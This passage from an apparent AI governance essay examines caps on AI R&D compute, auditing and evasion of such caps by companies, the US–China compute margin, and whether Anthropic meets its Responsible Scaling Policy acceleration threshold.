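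Safety might also need a different reallocation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can move compute into safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also makes customers wait longer for better models. In a version that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking compute only from customers, most of it early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but a compute rule can be used to supply safety research as well as to slow capability research.

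### Would such limits work?

An auditor would have to distinguish capabilities experiments from everything else a company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, and that companies could present it as something else. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. A company would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as harmless, and outside auditors would check its records.

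Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The formula implies that the extra compute would make its software progress about 16% faster. That would weaken the cap but not make it pointless. The minimum share for published safety research avoids some of this difficulty, because a company has little reason to hide valuable discoveries in work that its competitors can read.

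Companies could also move the work to chips that auditors don't see. Dean and Larsen list the use of external compute among the attacks that worry them most, and Lifland points out that a lab could use another company's public models for its research. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check both how many chips a company has and what it does with them.

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on the same exponents. With the same labour and 5% of the chips, a secret project would make software progress about a quarter as fast as the whole lab. If its AI agents had to run on those chips too, its progress might be only about a twentieth as fast. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a harder case, in which AI is already so capable that an intelligence explosion could finish within days, perhaps before inspectors noticed a breach. Tadepalli's argument makes this less likely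 for a small cluster, but it gives little reassurance about a country that breaks an agreement using all its data centres at once.

Moving research abroad is a larger version of the same problem, and the usual worry is that a US limit would let China catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading US lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar factor of 1.76 from the chips alone. The US lab could therefore give up a good deal of R&D compute before it fell behind. The more research depends on chips, the larger this margin is. But the margin disappears if China can steal the resulting models, and Parrack doesn't think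 US labs are on course to stop a state from doing so.

Researchers under a cap would also adapt by running smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. Some critics worry that scarcity would push labs to find methods that need far less compute, which would make later limits harder to enforce. But labs already have strong reasons to look for such methods, since an experiment that uses less compute frees chips for another one. Small experiments can also mislead, as the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers showed. Davidson mentions that much progress may come from algorithms that only work at larger scales, which small experiments would miss. He considers METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks evidence against this possibility.

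AI labour might also replace experiments much better than human labour can, because a sufficiently good AI researcher might predict most results without running the experiments. The table shows how much this would matter if a regulator froze R&D compute while AI multiplied labour by 4 or by 30. A factor of 30 is about the largest change for which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Software progress, labour 4× | Software progress, labour 30× |
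|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | 2.1× | 6.5× |
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 2.5× | 13× |
| No freeze, compute grows with labour | 4× | 30× |

At a fourfold uplift, the freeze works fairly well in every row. At thirtyfold, it nearly stops further acceleration if labour and compute are strong complements, but software progress can still become 13 times as fast if they substitute for each other as easily as Whitfill and Wu's baseline model suggests. Their other model suggests almost perfect complements, so the evidence doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. A regulator who begins early can learn from how labs respond while the rows still give similar results.

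This is one reason to prefer limits that can change. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for several layers of restrictions on AI R&D compute, adjusted as capabilities grow, because a pause doesn't give the most time at the capability levels where time matters most. Lifland and colleagues' August proposal would similarly raise or lower the required shares based on measured AI capabilities.

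### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's formal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", so whether the company has met it depends on what caused its acceleration. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, based on METR's public findings and the policy.

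The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if the speedup is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

On METR's central estimate, the first condition is close to being met, but METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR used Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses its fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much. If that pace was faster than METR's average, Anthropic would have to move at more than twice METR's baseline to meet the condition. However, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, so it could meet the condition before measurements show one.

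Tadepalli's argument matters for the second condition. If we credit AI with the chips that Anthropic bought because of it, METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, the company would then be moving at only 1.2 times its old pace, so the condition seems easy to meet.

If those chips count as compute, AI's share falls to 44%. In the same example, AI without the added chips would have brought Anthropic to 1.58 times its old pace, which is short of a doubling. Anthropic could then argue that it reached a doubling because compute grew faster. On a still stricter reading, AI would have to double the pace by itself. Even METR's 80% would fail that test, because it implies that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

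The word "plausibly" supports the broader readings, because the condition doesn't require proof that AI was the main cause. Many readers would find that plausible on METR's judgment alone. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic is getting a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, the condition would not be met however anyone counted the chips. But Anthropic would need good evidence for that explanation before it could rule out AI as the main cause.

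Counting the chips as compute would also create an odd incentive. Suppose AI makes researchers at two labs 2.5 times as productive. One lab keeps its R&D compute on the old trend, and its software progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast, entirely because of AI. The other buys chips to match the productivity gain, and its software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, but only 55% of that speedup would be attributed to AI. The second lab is moving faster and has more reason for caution, yet it could more easily argue that AI was not responsible. Anthropic could fix this by stating in the policy that compute added in response to AI counts as part of AI's effect.
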